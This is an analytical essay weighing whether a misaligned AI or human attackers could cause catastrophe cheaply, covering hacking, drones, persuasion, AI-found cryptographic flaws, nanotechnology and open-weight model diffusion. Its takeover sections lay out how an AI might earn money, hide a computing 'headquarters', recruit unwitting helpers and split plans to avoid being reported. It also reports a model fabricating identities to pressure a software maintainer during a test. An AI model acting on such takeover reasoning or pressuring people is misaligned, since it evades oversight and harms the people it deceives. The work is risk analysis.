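Such an attack would still face serious obstacles. Power and water companies use different equipment, and some can run parts of it by hand. The attacker would have to keep every kind of repair from working, in many places, for months. The NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered software in a ransom attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. That could be very harmful, but criminals who want a ransom have a reason to let the victim recover. A group that wanted only destruction would have no such reason. Lohn says terrorists have so far had relatively little technical skill, but AI could supply it.

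Software attacks seem more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than to cause one alone. Lohn writes that they could in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field. During a pandemic, for example, an attack on the companies that deliver food and masks could do far more harm than in an ordinary year. An attacker might also steal research that helps in making a weapon, or break into the computers that control laboratory equipment.

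A misaligned AI would have even more to gain from breaking into software than a human attacker, because it has no other way to start a takeover. Shulman's takeover scenario begins with such a break-in. But a successful break-in would give the AI only data, accounts and money. It would still need to find someone willing to sell it equipment and someone to operate that equipment.

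## Whether an AI could get drones, money and people cheaply

Drones seem well suited to an attacker with plenty of intelligence and no army. They cost far less than aircraft or most guided missiles, they carry no crew, and software already does some of the flying. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have produced a lot of evidence about the cost of drones and of stopping them.

### What it costs to stop a drone

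The cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of an attacking weapon with the cost of stopping it. It is like an offence-defence balance for a single weapon.

Most of the published figures are for the Shahed, an Iranian drone that flies to a target chosen before launch and explodes there. Russia builds its own version. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, uses a price of $35,000 per drone. A missile for the American Patriot air-defence system costs more than $3 million. Ukraine's Sting, a small drone that hunts other drones, costs about $2,500, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

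Iran may be able to make a Shahed for about $7,000. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) reports that the United States makes a more advanced copy for $35,000, and that a tractor costs about five times as much to make there as in Iran. The $7,000 estimate assumes that the same ratio holds for drones.

The table uses both prices. Its last row uses an estimate by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Ukraine spends about $10,000 for each Shahed it destroys (quoted in razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*). That is more than the price of one interceptor, presumably because some interceptors miss.

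| How the defender stops one drone | Cost | Defender's cost per $1 of a $35,000 drone | Defender's cost per $1 of a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot missiles | $6 million | $171 | $857 |
| One Patriot missile | $3 million | $86 | $429 |
| One interceptor drone, if it hits | $2,500 | $0.07 | $0.36 |
| Interceptor drones, allowing for misses | $10,000 | $0.29 | $1.43 |

The first row is included because American protocol is to fire at least two missiles at each target, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*. A defender using Patriots pays far more than the attacker whether a Shahed costs $7,000 or $35,000. A defender using interceptor drones pays somewhat more than the attacker at the lower price and less at the higher one.

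The ratio leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that the Iran war cost the United States about $40 billion, including $26.1 billion for munitions used in both attack and defence. The United States and its partners stopped up to 90% of Iran's missiles and drones, and the rest did between $4.0 billion and $9.4 billion of damage to American bases. If those they stopped had done as much damage on average as those that got through, the total damage could have been up to ten times as high. On that rough estimate, even very expensive interceptors may have been worth buying.

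Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem. Zelensky said that defenders used more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days of the Iran war, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*. The manufacturer made only about 600 of the most advanced type in all of 2025. By April the United States had used almost half its stock of that type, according to a CSIS estimate in Fortune (2026). CSIS expected restocking to take one to four years.

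### A year in the air over Ukraine

Cheap interceptors can make cheap drones poor value. CSIS found that up to the end of 2024 fewer than one in ten Shaheds hit its target, so each hit cost Russia about $350,000, compared with about $1 million for its most cost-effective missile. By the winter of 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 95 to 98% of Shaheds, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). At $35,000 each, that works out at $700,000 to $1.75 million for every drone that got through.

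Russia responded by fitting its drones with jet engines, which make them much faster. On 31 August Ukraine shot down only 79% of all the drones Russia launched. By late September it was stopping 55% of the jet drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. Two months later the figures were 77% of jet drones and 91% of the others, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. (Most of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the war looks.)

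The jet drones cost several times as much as the old ones, so Russia gave up some of its price advantage to get more of them through. Ukraine pays from $2,000 to $4 million to stop one, depending on what it fires, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026).

Ukraine was slow to recover partly because it had not manufactured enough interceptors. When the jet drones began arriving in large numbers, it already had interceptors that could catch them, but only a few hundred of the thousands it needed. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, also blame Ukraine's leaders for not seeing the change coming. An AI adviser might have helped them foresee it, but could not have supplied the missing interceptors without factories to build them.

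### What autonomy changes

The military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still fly most drones in Ukraine by remote control. A small front-line drone costs $300 to $400, but it needs an operator for the whole flight. If drones could find their own targets, a few people could launch thousands, and jamming the radio link would no longer stop them. Scharre expects armies to move, over several decades, to swarms of drones that coordinate with one another.

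He thinks such cheap weapons help small forces more than large ones. Ukraine, for example, spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats, which sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions in the Black Sea.

But defenders can use autonomy too. Ukraine's interceptors steer themselves at the end of their flight, which makes them more effective and reduces the skill their crews need, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, argues that defensive machines may also be cheaper, because they don't have to travel and can work in places their owners know well. An attacker's machines have to cope with unfamiliar surroundings and people trying to fool them. Scharre adds that drones seem to have made the front lines in Ukraine more static, because soldiers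 can't gather for an assault without a drone seeing them.

Autonomous drones would help an army more than they would help an AI acting alone, because the AI could already fly drones by radio without hiring pilots. It would still need people to build the drones, load them with explosives and carry them to the launch site.

### Why cheap drones do not make a cheap war

Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025. At $35,000 each they would have cost about $1.9 billion, though some were probably cheaper decoys. They did a lot of harm but did not defeat Ukraine. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

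Drones are cheap because a large industry makes them. One Russian factory reports making between 18,540 and 24,460 a year. Iran can make Shaheds cheaply partly because it already has the skills and materials to build more than a million cars a year. Almost 89% of Ukraine's drone makers depend on Chinese parts, and Ukraine's air defence also relies on American satellite services, as recent restrictions on those services showed (Euronews, *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*, 2026).

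Factories and launch sites are also much harder to hide than a computer program. In the Iran war, Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90% after about five days, while American and Israeli forces were bombing the country.

The best evidence that a small drone attack can do enormous damage is Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025. It used 117 small drones, which cost about $117,000 in total, to damage or destroy more than 40 aircraft at five Russian airbases. Just Security values the aircraft at more than $7 billion. But the $117,000 covered only the drones. Drones this small can't fly far, so Ukraine also had to smuggle them close to airbases deep inside Russia, and it had a government to organise that.

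A well-organised group might manage a smaller raid, especially against a place with no air defence, where the cost-exchange ratio doesn't matter because nobody is trying to stop the drones. Such a raid could kill many people, but it would come nowhere near devastating civilisation, and police and soldiers would be looking for the group afterwards.

An AI that wanted an air force might therefore do better to take over an existing one. This would be easier if armies had put AI in charge of their weapons, but they have been slow to adopt it. Scharre said in 2025 that the American military was at least five years behind the leading companies, and perhaps ten.

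### Whether AIs could outnumber people

Before it had any weapons, an AI could try to get money and helpers. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that it would not have to be cleverer than people to do this on a huge scale. He imagined an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and estimated how many copies could work at once.

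The estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky used figures based on a report by Cotra, in which training takes 10^30 arithmetical operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. If the copies then earned money and rented more computers, Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of them.

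These numbers are now dated, and they describe a hypothetical AI that Karnofsky supposed might arrive around 2036. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, but each user doesn't keep a copy of the model running all week. If each of them used a model for an hour a week, an average of about 7 million conversations would be going on at any moment. Those conversations would be spread across millions of unrelated tasks, and the models do some jobs very well and others badly. So AI today probably falls well short of Karnofsky's workforce in both numbers and range of skills, although both are growing quickly.

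Even 300 million AI copies would be dangerous only if they worked together against people. Karnofsky, like Shulman, assumes they would, so he doesn't expect rival companies' AIs to restrain one another.

People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and says they would need a "headquarters" where they could run safely. They might persuade people to rent property and servers for them, or use a company's machines while appearing to do its work. He thinks running only a few copies of an AI would not be enough protection, because one that escaped could rent the unused computing power and multiply. But a hidden headquarters would still depend on the power stations and chip factories that people run.

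### Earning, stealing and hiring

The cheapest way for an AI to get money may be to work for it. If one copy did online work for $20 an hour and cost $5 an hour to run, it would earn about $131,000 a year after running costs by working day and night, and 100 copies would earn about $13 million. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons. The hourly figures are invented, and 100 copies might not find that much work. If hundreds of millions of copies offered the same services, the price would collapse.

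This kind of work would attract little attention, since many businesses already use AI to do paid work. However, the AI would need somewhere to keep its earnings, and banks check their customers' identities. It could use cryptocurrency or another person's bank account, but that person might keep the money or tell others about the arrangement.

Theft, for example by exploiting software flaws, could bring in much more at once. But victims notice the loss, and then banks and the police look for the thief.

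An AI with money could hire people without having to win them over. Ordinary jobs are the easiest to hire for, because people deliver parcels, rent out rooms and assemble equipment for strangers every day, and few of them ask what it is for. A supplier of dangerous materials would ask more questions, and someone asked to do something obviously criminal might refuse or call the police, so the AI would have to persuade or deceive them.

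### What the persuasion experiments found

In the most realistic experiment so far, an AI that secretly tried to influence people achieved very little. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote.

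Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. In standard deviations, the shift was about ten times as large as the other group's.

The secret approach failed largely because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of that group still never saw a mention.

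Real influence campaigns also struggle to get people's attention. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that both used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, but hardly anyone seemed to notice their AI-written social media comments. The Russian operators had more success with faked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

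AI can be very persuasive once people are listening. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI changed opinions 41 to 52% more than a written message from the same model, and that 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

An AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which an AI tried to persuade people to sign real petitions using their own names and email addresses. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

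AI has even outperformed professional fundraisers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants talked by text with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average. This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The evidence is weak, though, because participants could lose at most £1 and the money went to a good cause.

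### Changing opinions and finding an accomplice

A small effect on many people can matter a lot in an election, because a shift of one percentage point among 100 million voters is a million votes. But an attacker who needs someone to do a particular job needs a large effect on one person, and the average change in a big group is weak evidence of whether that is possible.

The petition experiments are more relevant, because they measured what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the methods that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their minds but the least effective way to get them to sign. The AI also got more signatures from people who already supported the cause than from people who didn't. So an attacker might do better to look for people who already share its aims than to try to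 convert others. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so these results don't show how many people would help with a serious crime.

An AI could make up for a low success rate in recruiting helpers by messaging a great many people, which is cheap but risks exposure. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help, writing to 100,000 people would yield about ten helpers, which might be all the AI needed. But if one person in 100 reported the message to the police, the police would receive 1,000 reports.

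The risk continues after people agree to help. The next table shows the chance that nobody reports the attacker, if each helper decides independently:

| Number of helpers | If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | If each has a 2% chance | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 90% | 59% |
| 50 | 95% | 36% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.004% | almost zero |

People who think they are doing an ordinary job might belong in the first column, while those who know they are helping with a mass killing might belong in the last or do worse, unless they want it to happen. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to divide its plan into harmless-looking tasks and tell nobody what they are for.

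States already deceive people in this way. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. But people set up the centre, using ChatGPT as one of their tools. An AI acting alone has so far been less successful. When Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software project's maintainer during AISI's test, the maintainer refused.

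An AI that earned money online and paid a few people to do ordinary jobs would keep its startup costs low and arouse little suspicion. Large thefts, open recruitment and drone factories would make it much more visible. So an AI without an army would gain most from a plan that needed little equipment and very few helpers.

A biological attack might fit that description, though a drone war doesn't. An AI could hire unsuspecting people to rent a room or receive deliveries. The laboratory work would be harder to disguise, because it needs a trained person to work on it for a long time, and that person is the most likely of the helpers to realise what they are making.

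## Attacks that nobody has thought of yet

People have already thought of pathogens, software flaws and drones, so they can at least argue about how to defend against them. Much of the worry about superintelligent AI concerns weapons that nobody has imagined yet, which might be even cheaper.

### A better plan than any on the list

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* argues that people could defend against each of the AI's weapons. Demski thinks this proves little, because a misaligned superintelligence that decided to kill people would probably find a better method than any people can come up with. The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar complaint about RAND's three routes to extinction.

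A person can reasonably predict who will win a contest without predicting how. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without foreseeing a single move. But even the best player in the world can't win with a lone king against a king and queen. The comparison therefore supports Demski only if the AI starts from a position it can win from, and sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep it out of such a position.

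Supporters of the argument can't simply describe the missing weapon. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

- If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, then by definition finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence.
- A convincing description of a cheap and simple weapon would help someone build it.
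- A really strong argument that something will cause extinction would probably lead people to prevent it, so the prediction would turn out false.

Nielsen once heard an AI investor complain that people who predict doom never describe convincingly how it would happen. He understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving. He also points out that the paradoxes apply whether or not the danger is real, so they make it hard to argue well for either side.

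### Whether anyone can test the claim

Critics object that no evidence could refute an argument like this. If someone shows that a defence works, supporters of the argument can say that the AI would find another attack, and if years pass without a catastrophe, they can say that AI isn't clever enough yet. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence that its title would lead readers to expect.

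The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. A superintelligent defender would presumably find better defences than any that people can list, so a list of frightening weapons would also prove little.

I think the objection is a good reason not to be confident about unknown weapons, but it doesn't show that there are none.

 A claim about undiscovered weapons would be hard to test whether it was true or false.

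Refuting a list of plans does prove something, and a formula shows how much. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone checks the list, that a workable plan exists. Let *q* be the chance that, if one exists, people's list includes it. If every plan on the list turns out to fail, then

chance that a workable plan still exists = *p* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p* × *q*)

Suppose *p* is 50%:

| Chance that the list would include a workable plan | Chance that one exists after every listed plan fails |
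|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Refuting the attacks people have listed should be very reassuring if people are good at thinking of attacks, but it should hardly change anyone's mind if Demski is right that a superintelligence would think of far better ones. The disagreement is therefore largely about *q*, and past cases where experts missed something give some evidence about it.

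### What the designers of Castle Bravo missed

In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen recounts that the designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers believed that only the lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, which fuels the reaction, much faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though people dispute how many.

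Nielsen uses the test as an example of a danger "latent in nature" that outstanding scientists failed to anticipate. It shows that experts can badly misjudge a material they chose. It is weaker evidence that cheap unknown weapons exist, because the scientists were surprised by how powerful an existing weapon was, and only a government could have afforded to build it.

Physicists also got a more important calculation right. In 1946 they concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth.

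### Weaknesses that AI has found in cryptography

The best recent evidence that AI can find attacks experts have missed comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

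Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher worked with the model, mostly advising it on how to organise the project. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics HAWK relies on.

The attack halved HAWK's effective key size, so its keys would need to be twice as long to give the same security. For the smallest version, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. Breaking the larger versions is still impractical.

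Mathematicians had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. One copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. The attack was new, but specialists already knew where a weakness might lie. People have also broken candidate standards without AI, including SIKE, which could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

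The next discoveries affected cryptography that, unlike HAWK, was already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before anyone found them, like the dangers Nielsen describes. Neither company has named the algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse, of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery his agency had learned of from the United States was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

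These findings suggest that people's lists of attacks are far from complete, even in a field where experts are paid to look for them. But the new attacks AI found were of a familiar kind, since cryptographers have always expected that someone might find a mathematical weakness, so they are not enough to support Demski's argument.

### How quickly defenders can respond

Defending against the attack on HAWK was easy because nobody depended on the scheme. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

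Cryptography already in use takes much longer to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. These restrictions give defenders time, but other developers may make the same discoveries. The two companies had planned to move their own systems to newer standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems to newer standards by the end of 2030.

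The newer standards already existed because people had spent years preparing for quantum computers. According to Whitehouse, they protect about 70% of British internet traffic. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Preparing for quantum computers therefore also helped against a danger that people had not foreseen.

However, a new standard can't protect a message that someone has already copied. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, and warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this matters. Suppose a message must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the old system takes *y*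 years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years. Some messages will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital takes four years to change systems, the old cryptography has to stay secure for 24 years. If it protects only passwords that expire in a day, it has to stay secure for just over four years.

The replacements may have weaknesses too. In November Anthropic shared a separate theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind several of the new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs a large quantum computer and, against those standards, vastly more computation than attacks that are already impractical. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will make the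 standards easier to break. It still recommends moving to them, as well as combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems so that their owners can quickly replace any method that fails.

Being able to replace a method that fails is sensible preparation for an unknown attack, because the owners don't have to know in advance which method that will be. It works less well outside software, where replacing something may mean rebuilding it, and people can't replace vulnerable organs such as the lungs in the same way.

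### From mathematics to physical weapons

An AI can look for a flaw in a cipher by thinking and running programs, because the cipher's rules are completely known. Nielsen describes three barriers to discovery in general: some ideas are hard to think of, some discoveries need expensive equipment, and some need experiments. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson, for example, were very clever but still had to build an enormous particle accelerator.

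Nielsen expects superintelligence to do best where people already have very accurate theories. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, is a discovery people made mostly by thinking. Medicine is different because the human body depends on accidents of evolution. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could work out from theory alone which molecules human bodies use.

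Pathogens have the same problem, since their effects depend on the details of human bodies. The Castle Bravo nuclear test suggests the problem can arise even in physics. A cleverer designer might have noticed how much the predicted yield depended on lithium-7 and asked for a measurement, but someone would still have had to carry out that measurement.

Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments without removing the need for them. Suppose developing a weapon takes 200 experiments, each lasting a week and depending on the result of the last. The work would take nearly four years. If a better theory cut the number to 20, it would take about five months. The attacker would save more than three years, but would still need a laboratory and risk discovery each week.

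Checking ideas can also be slow. Besides the attack on HAWK, Mythos Preview found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic says the model took a week to find it, and two researchers who weren't experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They could check the HAWK attack much more easily by running it. To check a new weapon that way, an attacker would have to build it and test it.

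Still, nobody knows how much an AI could work out from existing theories and measurements. Nielsen expects that many new phenomena are hidden in existing theories and that superintelligence will eventually find them. To show how hard this is, he noted in 2023 that physicists had spent 20 years studying water from first principles and, as far as he knew, still couldn't derive the standard equations for how it flows. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so the example may be a poor guide to what AI will soon be able to do.

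### Molecular nanotechnology

The standard speculative example of a weapon AI might invent is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines the size of large molecules that build things by joining molecules in exact positions. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined that these machines, which he called assemblers, could build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

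If such machines are possible, an attacker might need to make only one. Drexler gave the example of a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines if they didn't run out of material. He warned that machines like this could escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". An AI that could make them would no longer need human workers or large factories, which is why Yudkowsky has often used nanotechnology as an example of how an AI could quickly gain physical power.

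Supporters point out that nature already has molecular machines. Every living cell contains ribosomes, and bacteria copy themselves from simple materials. Nielsen suggests that something a little like grey goo has happened before. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen. They spread across the planet, and the oxygen very likely poisoned many other forms of life.

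The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny "fingers", that there would be no room for them all, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon, so machines like them would be limited in what they could build. Drexler said his machines would not have to work the way enzymes do.

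Neither man could settle the matter by argument. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurate such machines might become, and recommended experiments. Some bacteria kill people even though they can't make steel, so Smalley's objection is weaker against weapons than against universal assemblers.

Later work also made grey goo look less likely as an accident. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could use molecular machines without building any that could copy themselves in the wild, and that deliberate misuse was the greater danger. Robert Freitas had calculated in 2000 that machines consuming the living world would need about 20 months if they worked slowly enough for their heat to raise global temperatures by only about 4°C. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect. The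 heat might give defenders some warning, but they would still need a way to stop the machines.

No one has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, and nobody knows what the first would cost. If an AI could design one from existing theory and have it made in an ordinary laboratory, the first might cost very little. If it took decades of experiments with specialised equipment, it would be more like building a new chip industry, which a small group could neither afford nor easily hide.

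## Who has the strongest AI, and whether access to it can be limited

A few companies have the strongest AI, and they usually learn what a new model can do before outsiders can use it. If they and their governments use that time well, defenders could be ready for a cheap attack before anyone else can try it.

### Two clocks

Whether defenders are ready depends on how fast a dangerous capability spreads and how fast people can build and install the defence. Suppose the defence takes *D* months, people see the danger coming *W* months before any model has the capability, and attackers get a model that has it *G* months after the first one appears. If work starts as soon as people see the danger, then

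months without protection = *D* − *W* − *G*

A result of zero or less means the defence is ready in time. The table uses a *G* of five months, which is close to recent estimates for hacking:

| Defence | Time it takes | Months without protection if there is no warning | The same, with a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a software patch within two weeks | Half a month | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI moving their own systems to newer cryptography | About 7 months | 2 | 0 |
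| Snyder-Beattie's respirators, building methods and disease detection | About 28 months | 23 | 11 |
| British organisations moving their highest-priority systems to newer cryptography | About 49 months | 44 | 32 |

(The cryptography times run from December 2026, and Snyder-Beattie's from August 2025, when he described his plan. They are all targets, so the work may take longer.)

Five months is enough time for most software repairs, but much too short to install defences in millions of buildings or replace old equipment across a country.

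### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of *G*, because an attacker can download one and remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

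The gap seems to be longer for hacking. In July AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap at the upper end of AISI's July range. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, the strongest closed model of June. Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during AISI's test in July. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone with enough computers can now run a model with similar hacking skills.

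The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but by only four to six months on public ones. Perhaps some developers had trained their models on the public questions. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer. But some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model, because they can buy resold access to a closed one.

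A capability can also become much cheaper once it spreads. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The largest open-weight models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 40 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. An attacker would probably rent servers rather than buy the cards. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on one person's gaming computer matched the leading models from a year or less before.

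Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because a model that is good at programming is also good at finding flaws in programs. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's rival open model, which scored 85.7%.

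### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer always runs out, because the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large enrichment plants, but eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. She thinks any attempt to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists permanently would likewise become more invasive and less effective.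 *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that limiting the spread of advanced AI gets harder as more companies build it, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

People can still lengthen the buffer. Toner supports modest delays before companies release powerful models openly, which would increase *G*, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which would increase *W*. Her example is a warning that models were already close to helping novices make known pathogens, so people should start preparing. The later laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, which suggests that the warning came early. But a false alarm of this kind does little harm if people prepare by, say, stockpiling masks, which would help in any pandemic.

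One way to use the buffer is to give defenders the new model first, so that the people who maintain widely used software can use it to find and fix flaws in their code. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, so an attacker who gets an equally good open-weight model five months later should find many of them already fixed. Toner stresses that much of the useful work doesn't need AI. Power and water companies could train their staff, for example, and governments could plan how to recover from a large cyberattack.

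A drawback of early access is that attackers can study the resulting fixes, sometimes before users receive them. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

Defenders also need enough people to make and install the repairs. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the many serious flaws that came to light in October, which some called "Black October". The specialists who respond to such emergencies were under strain. Lambert sees this as a sign that the system was working, but expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

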